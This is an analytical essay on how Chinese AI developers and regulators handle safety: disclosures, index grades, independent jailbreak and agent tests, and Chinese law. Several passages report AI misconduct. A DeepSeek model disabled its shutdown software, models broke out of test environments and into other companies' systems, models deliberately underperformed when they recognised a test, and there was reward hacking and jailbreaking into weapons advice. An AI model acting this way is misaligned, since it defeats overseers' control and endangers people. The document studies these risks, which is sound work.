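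In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, with a long supplement that included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek added material on safety in response to the reviewers. The supplement compared R1 with other companies' models, and some of the results were unflattering. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, cites a jailbreak rate for R1 up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

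DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had resolved the problem. That system checks conversations on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads R1 runs it without those checks unless they build a replacement. For an open-weight model, the result without the system therefore matters more.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing a poor result for its own model, which a company interested only in its image would not do. But the evaluation came eight months after the launch, when anyone who wanted R1 already had it and DeepSeek had moved on to V3.1. The supplement also covers other subjects that DeepSeek seldom discusses. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's CRFM research centre, cites the supplement on training data but still finds it unclear whether material such as e-books came from DeepSeek's own web crawling or from existing datasets.

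The peer-reviewed paper did not set a new standard for DeepSeek's releases. The V3.2 technical report, from December 2025, concentrates on reasoning, coding and tool use, and has nothing comparable to R1's safety supplement. The later V4 and V4.1 fall under SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had published tests in all three dangerous areas for a frontier text model. DeepSeek may have published narrower results for these models, such as a jailbreak test, but the finding rules out the kind of report that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their strongest models.

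DeepSeek describes its safety work in general terms in a public document on how it trains its models, Arab48 reports. The company says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, is developing internal systems for managing risk, and uses special training data to bring its models closer to human values. It also concedes that its models can produce false information and that it cannot guarantee to prevent this. None of this would count under SemiAnalysis's rules, because readers cannot connect the description to a result for V3.2 or any other model.

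DeepSeek made its fullest safety disclosure when a scientific journal could ask for it. The company could evidently run and publish such an evaluation, at least for ordinary harmful requests. It has had less reason to do so for a product launch, which no reviewer can delay.

### Z.ai and Alibaba

Z.ai set the most encouraging Chinese example in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it released in stages, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of model weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes this comment and also reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's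 work and trained it to reject malicious tasks.

Z.ai relies on open release, so delaying the weights hurts the company, but outsiders cannot verify its stated reason for the delay.

Z.ai also published results on hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 when it came out. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can confirm that a vulnerability is real, it scored 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's result. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports these figures as a triumph for Chinese cyber defence. But the same skill at finding flaws would also help attackers, so Z.ai was in effect advertising its model with dangerous-capability results.

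Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities joined Z.ai and several Chinese security firms in further trials, in which the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. Bringing in these partners was a step forward for Z.ai, which had told the Future of Life Institute earlier in the year that it had not commissioned independent dangerous-capability tests before release. However, the partners were collaborators rather than independent testers, and the number of flaws found measures the model's capability but not how easily a criminal could get past its safeguards.

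Z.ai also set up a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger from its website and said that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, connects the change to Beijing's rules on how companies disclose such flaws, and concludes that even developers who want to disclose depend on what the government allows. Government decisions, more than the companies' own, may therefore explain some of what Chinese developers leave unpublished.

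Alibaba's better disclosures are in its research papers. In June 2026 its Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The team argued that developers cannot simply patch this behaviour, because it results from training a model hard against an imperfect measure of success. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, so Alibaba was publishing research on one of the year's most serious safety problems. SemiAnalysis's count would include such a paper only if it also reported a safety result for a particular release.

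Colville read technical papers from several Chinese developers and found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and of some that crashed the developer's own infrastructure. He found no report in these papers of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing a security incident on someone else's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their models hacked outside organisations.

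That contrast has at least three possible explanations. Chinese agents may not have been capable enough to cause such accidents, Chinese developers may not have run the tests in which they happen, or the developers may have had accidents and not disclosed them. Neither country generally requires public disclosure. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, and the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to inform the public. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for disclosing their accidents anyway, which exposed them to investigation and embarrassment, whatever the explanation for Chinese developers' silence.

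### The AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares Chinese and Western developers by the same criteria, which SemiAnalysis did not do. The institute collected public documents and survey answers, and independent experts graded each company. Anthropic received a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral an F.

Western developers' grades range from C+ to F, and Chinese developers' from D- to F. The best Western developer is therefore well ahead of the best Chinese one, but two Western developers score below Z.ai and Alibaba, so whether a company is Western is a poor guide to its grade.

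Like SemiAnalysis's count, the grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, which covers the December 2025 edition, lists the areas the experts graded: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety grade explicitly depends on whether a company has published a concrete strategy for managing catastrophic risks. The review and the index are therefore not independent findings of poor safety work, because both mark a company down for the same missing documents.

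Not answering the institute's survey may also have hurt companies' grades, because it gave the experts less to credit. All three companies that received an F left it unanswered, but so did Alibaba, which got a D-.

Small differences between grades deserve little weight, because they could come from the experts' judgement as easily as from anything the companies did. In December 2025 Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-, and by July two of the three Chinese companies had slipped. Over the same period, Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose from an F to a D-, even though it published no framework.

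In the index's December edition, reviewers commended practices that Chinese regulation requires or encourages, including content labels and incident reports, and judged that these gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western companies had. The index covers only three of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review and omits ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot, among others. The evidence for the July grades predates Z.ai's decision to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

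## How do Chinese models perform in independent safety tests?

Chinese models usually do worse than the leading closed American models when outsiders test whether they will help with hacking or dangerous biology. But the gap depends heavily on the test, and some newer Chinese models do better than their predecessors. American models have also failed such tests.

Independent tests are useful because Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own, as SemiAnalysis's review showed. To make a model refuse dangerous requests, a developer has to collect examples, train the model on them, attack the trained model and train it again. Outsiders can test for the effects of this work without the developer's help. If a model complies with nearly every dangerous request, its developer probably spent little on teaching it to refuse.

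Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a developer can copy it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which may include refusals that the other model's developer paid to train. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, who tested the security skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, suggested the model may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

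Tests can also miss safety work. A tester who downloads the weights does not encounter the filters a developer runs on its own service. Refusal tests do not measure monitoring inside the company or protection against theft, which were among the larger American safety costs of 2026. Tests can also overstate safety, because some models recognise a test and may then behave better than they would for an ordinary user.

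### GLM-5.2's refusals

The worst result comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology (which could serve medicine or weapons). GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

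SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on such tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2's capabilities make its lack of refusals a more serious problem than it would be in a weak model.

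CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more mixed evidence about Z.ai's safety training than the zero refusals, which might suggest that the company did none on these subjects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, completed the assessment on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release.

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did |
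|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working software exploit | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| 31 public attacks designed to hijack an AI agent | None succeeded |
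| Automated hijacking attacks adapted to each model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones |

The first two rows largely reconcile CAISI's results with SaferAI's. In the 30 requests, the user stated a bad purpose. The ten exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and tests how powerful an exploit it can build. A legitimate security researcher might also want such an exploit. GLM-5.2 evidently declines when a user declares bad intentions but helps with the same kind of work when the user doesn't. This offers little protection against a competent criminal, who has no reason to declare bad intentions.

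Z.ai therefore either paid for some refusal training or copied it, and stopped well short of what Anthropic did. If it had trained the model to refuse more, it would have lost some legitimate users. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A model that refuses all exploit work is much less useful to defenders.

CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may apply to its service, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra filters switched on. This favours the American companies if the results are used to judge how carefully each company trained its model. The comparison is still a fair measure of what a malicious user can obtain, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and nobody outside Anthropic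 is supposed to have Claude's weights.

The biology result is also limited because CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI is also part of the government of the United States, China's main rival. But CAISI reported where GLM-5.2 did well, including on hijacking, so its report doesn't read like an attempt to make Chinese models look bad.

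### DeepSeek's progress since 2025

CAISI's earlier comparison, the *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* of September 2025, had much worse results for the Chinese models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek has since replaced R1-0528, so these figures serve best as a historical baseline.

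The most detailed recent results come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 between 4 and 25 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. At the time, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

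Fangcun said V4.1 did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, reported that V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas.

The model's weakest result was on shutdown. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software intended to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The model apparently obeys that instruction, but operators most need a shutdown control in situations they did not foresee, when they may not have given it. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being instructed not to interfere with that agent.

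Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface, so unlike CAISI it tested the model as DeepSeek serves it. It said it took no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, which protects its independence but limits what it could see. METR and Redwood Research, by comparison, found their exploit in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI let them examine its internal systems.

The model often appeared to recognise that Fangcun was evaluating it. Some of its improvement over earlier versions could therefore come from getting better at spotting tests, and Fangcun itself warned that behaviour in ordinary use might differ. The progress is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The improvement is also in how the model behaves as an agent, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's refusals have become harder to break since CAISI measured them in 2025.

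Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the assessment did not identify "safety problems specific to DeepSeek", and that he wanted to highlight problems common to large models. As a Chinese company, Fangcun has obvious reasons to be tactful about a national champion like DeepSeek, but Li has a good case, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also exceeded their authority in 2026, sometimes with much worse consequences.

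### Chinese institutions as testers

A Reuters report in The Straits Times called Fangcun's assessment an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly examining a Chinese model. Other Chinese institutions test more models at once and usually focus less on any one developer.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute with its own published safety framework, also produces risk reports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai), and the other five were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The tests included no DeepSeek models.

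Their February report updates results in five areas: hacking, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without human supervision. These areas include several of the loss-of-control dangers that worry Western safety researchers, and they go far beyond the political content that Chinese regulators focus on.

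The laboratory tested hacking partly with puzzles in which an agent must break into a server and retrieve hidden text. Models solved easy and moderately hard puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. These results were soon out of date, as by August Z.ai and its partners were reporting that they had found thousands of verified vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3.

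The deception results should last longer. The laboratory found that a model can become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data is flawed. It also tested remedies. One training method reduced models' opinion shifts under manipulation by up to 62 per cent, but safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools.

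The laboratory's first report, in 2025, found that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion between agents, although no tested model was above its early-warning line for hacking. DeepSeek's gains in October 2026 were on one set of tests, and one company's models can improve while the industry as a whole gets more dangerous, especially if capabilities are growing faster than safeguards.

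The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's July 2025 tests were largely anonymous. A regulator could use them to press a particular company to improve, but outsiders cannot tell from the published averages whether that company did.

All this testing counts as Chinese spending on safety, and much of the laboratory's share is presumably public money. It weakens the claim that Chinese institutions ignore frontier risks. But it is only limited evidence that developers would bear comparable costs themselves, because a test by an outside institute costs Alibaba or Moonshot nothing unless the company changes a model or postpones a release in response.

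### Western models' failures

In January 2026, a Fudan University team ran the same tests on six Chinese and Western models, most of them American (Ma et al., *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, 2026). All six were highly vulnerable when the team attacked their safeguards, with worst-case safety rates below 6 per cent. Ordinary users would see far better behaviour. Still, since the Western models were vulnerable too, it is hard to treat a successful jailbreak of a Chinese model as evidence that Chinese developers are especially neglectful.

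The Next Web reports that another tester, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these jailbreaks works across many kinds of request. xAI's failure is unsurprising given its poor marks elsewhere, but Google is one of the three companies that usually set the standard for Western safety work.

Part of the gap may have more to do with openness than nationality. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia. Opus did better than all three, both on standard benchmarks and against automated attacks that adapted to the model. A single vendor-funded study with one American open-weight model can't settle the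 matter, but it suggests that people who compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, as SaferAI did, may be attributing to China a difference they would also find between open and closed American models.

Chinese and American models have both done badly in loss-of-control tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Frontier Security, an American research company quoted in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). American models had tried to breach other companies' websites after similar escapes, but Kimi K3 did not.

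This was a better outcome than OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but the models faced different tasks in different environments, so it does not show that Kimi K3 is the safer model. Frontier Security's founder, Yaron Singer, concluded from the test that the public version of Kimi lacked the necessary guardrails, which he said "makes this a very good hacking model". Chinese developers' own technical papers leave unclear whether their models are capable of such an escape, but this case shows that at least one was by August 2026. The public learned of it from an outside tester.

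### Moonshot's response to outside findings

Mindgard, a British AI security company, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers running it and connect to the internet. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work.

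Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and followed up a week later. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports Mindgard's claim that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot then said it was conducting an internal review, welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussions with Mindgard. It also criticised the decision to publish, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Moonshot had known since July and that Mindgard had withheld key details of the method.

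Press attention seems to have done more than Mindgard's warning to get a reply from Moonshot. The unanswered emails might mean that Moonshot did not care, or only that nobody was reading the inbox. Either way, it apparently had no working channel for outside researchers to report a serious flaw, and such a channel is one of the cheapest safety measures available.

Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. If so, Moonshot tests how its models handle dangerous requests but doesn't publish the results, which outsiders could not have inferred from the lack of published documents. The claim is compatible with Mindgard's findings, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. Moonshot could support the claim with little effort by publishing the number of requests, their subjects and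 the share refused with and without a jailbreak.

### How open weights make safeguards harder to repair

Moonshot can correct Kimi on its own service but not in the copies that other people have downloaded. xAI and Google, by contrast, can patch Grok and Gemini for every user once they learn of a jailbreak. An open-weight developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want the model for harmful purposes have good reason to keep the old one.

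People who want to misuse an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face, and that making one requires little expertise or money. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it measured only how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

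This problem affects American open-weight models just as much. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size. A developer's largest open models therefore depend most on safeguards that users can remove.

Weak refusals are therefore harder to interpret in an open-weight model than in a closed one. If Z.ai expects malicious users to strip out its refusal training, it can expect less safety from the same spending than Anthropic can, so it might reasonably spend less even if it cares as much about safety. Z.ai chose to publish the weights, so this doesn't excuse it, but a fair comparison should count safety measures more heavily if they still work after a download.

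One such measure is to test more before release, while the developer can still change its mind. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay was similar in length to OpenAI's pause in August, but Z.ai gave up control of the model when it published the weights.

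Moonshot tried a more durable method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

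Removing data works better than teaching a model to refuse in one respect, because the model remains less capable even if a user strips out its refusals. It also makes Moonshot's model less useful to customers who want to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot's motive is less certain, because Beijing had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology the week before, and the company may have been anticipating them.

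Outsiders can check this claim more easily than most because, once the weights are public, they can train K3.1 Pro on hacking data and measure how much of the missing ability returns. OpenAI did much the same with its own open-weight model. If the ability returns after a few days of cheap training, Moonshot's method will have made the model little safer. If specialists need months to restore it, the method would give other open-weight developers a way to make a real sacrifice for safety without keeping their models closed.

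## What safety costs does Chinese law already impose?

Chinese law already requires AI developers to run tests, wait for approval and restrict their products. Most of these requirements are meant to control content and protect users, and few binding rules address the dangers of frontier AI that Western safety spending targets.

Donald Trump claimed that "China has no guardrails" on AI in an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November 2026 (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" in its race with China. His interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump replied that everything President Xi says there is law (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous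 pour l'IA*). This reply weakens his claim, because a leader whose word is law can impose any guardrails he likes.

Xiao Qian, deputy head of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, said in response to Trump that China had built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with dedicated rules for human-like AI and for agents (*涉AI，特朗普最新表态*, 环球时报, the Chinese edition of Global Times, 2026).

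A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a state review, and American federal law has no equivalent. Trump's claim is therefore false as a general description of Chinese AI law. It would be stronger if he meant limits on dangerous capabilities, which California and the European Union address in law and China so far does not.

### Before a public launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before the public can use a service that could influence public opinion, its provider must register it by carrying out a security assessment and filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a provider breaks the rules and won't correct the problem, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

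Regulators review only fully developed models, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 filings, so the developer has to finish its model first. It then tests the model against requirements from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published them in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators judge applications by it, so a company that wants approval effectively has to meet it.

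The 2024 requirements set these minimums:

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

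The developer draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that it must write and maintain. Under the requirement in the last row, the developer can't pass with a model that refuses anything remotely political.

The pass marks suit offensive or forbidden speech better than catastrophic misuse. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. If the questions were about making a pathogen, one useful answer might be all a malicious user needs.

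Writing and checking a few thousand questions costs little compared with training a frontier model. Waiting for registration is a bigger burden. Qian finds that registration typically takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 looks short by comparison. However, a Chinese developer can keep training its next model while it waits, whereas Anthropic postponed training.

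Leading developers also seem to go through the wait only once. The registry lists general model families. Qian found, for example, that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came under a single "DeepSeek" entry. A second registry, for algorithms that generate content, was supposed to track updates, but only a few developers refiled updated models between 2022 and 2023. The burden is therefore heaviest for a newcomer releasing its first chatbot and lightest for an established developer releasing a much more capable new version. A system built around frontier risk would instead place the heaviest burden on the more capable model.

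Regulators may have examined R1 despite the missing entries, because officials could ask for tests of a new version without adding it to the public registry. Outsiders can't tell from the registry whether they did.

Registration also doesn't cover AI that a company uses only internally, research that it keeps from the public, or services it offers abroad. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any launch. Registration wouldn't cover a similar test by a Chinese developer. The exclusion of overseas services matters for open-weight models, which people outside China can download and run without dealing with a Chinese regulator.

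### Labels, incidents, companions and agents

Beijing has added further duties since 2023, including labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. Providers must put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The rules also bind the platforms that distribute the content. Labels help people recognise fakes, but they don't stop a model from attacking a power grid.

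The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, also from 2025, are binding too. Most companies must report a serious incident to the authorities within four hours, though Colville notes that they need not tell the public. These rules are more relevant to frontier safety than the labels are. An AI agent breaking into another company's network would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, whatever the cause, but a model deceiving its testers without damaging anything probably would not.

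Binding rules for providers of human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft focused mainly on emotional dependence. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. The rules have already led companies to drop a working product, which is better evidence of a real burden than a signed pledge. South China Morning Post reported in July 2026, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that two of China's largest developers were withdrawing a feature their customers used.

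The policy on AI agents comes closest to Western worries about loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. They called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over decisions.

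The May policy is best treated as guidance until China has a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Beijing has begun drafting. Outlook India describes the policy as "rules" that "require" these improvements, but an instruction to improve is hard to enforce without a measure of what is good enough. Beijing would also hardly need a mandatory standard if the policy already bound developers to specific measures.

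| Rule | Does it bind developers? | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (2023) | Yes | Public opinion, social stability, users |
| National standard for the security assessment (2025) | Formally no, in practice yes | The same |
| Labelling (2025) | Yes | People who might mistake AI content for the real thing |
| Incident reporting (2025) | Yes | Networks and data |
| Human-like services (July 2026) | Yes | Users' mental health, especially that of the young |
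| Agent policy (May 2026) | Probably not by itself | Users, systems and human control |

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 31 risks in the security assessment show fairly precisely what regulators want developers to prevent. The first group contains violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice.

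None of the 31 risks is about the ability to break into computers, design a pathogen or evade human control. A question about building a bomb could fall under terrorism, and a developer might well include some in its question bank. But a test of forbidden answers would still miss some of these abilities. A developer has to give an agent tools and a task and watch what it does to find out whether it would break out of its test environment.

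TC260 did mention frontier risks in the 2024 requirements. It told developers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of models for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no test, sample or pass mark to these risks, so a developer could do nothing about them and still meet every numerical requirement.

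Tests by a state-backed body suggest that registration has left serious gaps. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more sophisticated prompt attacks. The academy rated two of the 15 models as high risk and nine as medium risk.

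These were downloadable coding models, so they may have behaved worse than the same companies' registered services. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, tested two of the chatbots themselves. Its newsletter, Lingua Sinica, reports that the group got instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The group used a trick that took about five minutes and had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it.

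The group tested R1 on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filters were presumably running. It judged the instructions accurate but does not say that a chemist or biologist checked them. Both models now have successors, but the episode shows that a company could satisfy the Chinese regulator while its chatbot remained easy to misuse for purposes any government would want to prevent.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

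The Chinese government's fullest statement on frontier AI dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework, has no legal force. TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024 and presented it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 has published a new version every September since.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the differences between the versions in a television interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The first version concentrated on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The second added principles for trustworthy AI and wider effects, including those on jobs and ethics. The third focuses on agents, because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

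The second version of the framework had already moved much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the Chinese government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, but kept the Communist Party's focus on the content of information. The framework also named AI help with weapons of mass destruction as a danger.

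TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from China's state news agency (新华网). Clause 2.1.1(d) of the framework covers models that depart from expected behaviour. To complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

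TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) supports this clause with cases reported in the industry. Some models disabled the script that was meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In a third case, models trying to improve their test scores exploited flaws in their environment and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 names no company, but the third case closely resembles OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

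Clause 2.2.3(c) adds that an agent with a legitimate goal could decide by itself to launch a cyberattack and carry it out without warning. The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and might advance faster than humans can foresee or control. A reader could easily mistake these passages for an American developer's safety policy.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, which has plans for each capability threshold, Framework 3.0 imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to a SemiAnalysis review reported by The Indian Express. China's foreign ministry said the framework sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

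TC260's framework does consider capability. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, then matching safeguards to the grade. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column, describes five levels. Under the framework's appendix on agents, developers would give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, get a person's approval for high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. These measures would cost money and slow agents down, but the law doesn't require them.

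Wen still expects the framework to have some effect, because regulators can judge companies against it. Chinese developers have good reasons to keep officials happy, so a recommendation from a body this close to the internet regulator probably has more influence than a similar document would in the United States. It is impossible to say how much more without examples of a regulator penalising someone for ignoring the framework.

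The framework also mixes safety with other aims. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its first priority, and clause 2.1.4(c) lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the inherent safety risks of AI. An American official could accept most of the passages on deceptive models but reject that clause outright, so there is more agreement on the dangers than on what "AI safety" includes.

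### Could Beijing extend these rules to frontier risks?

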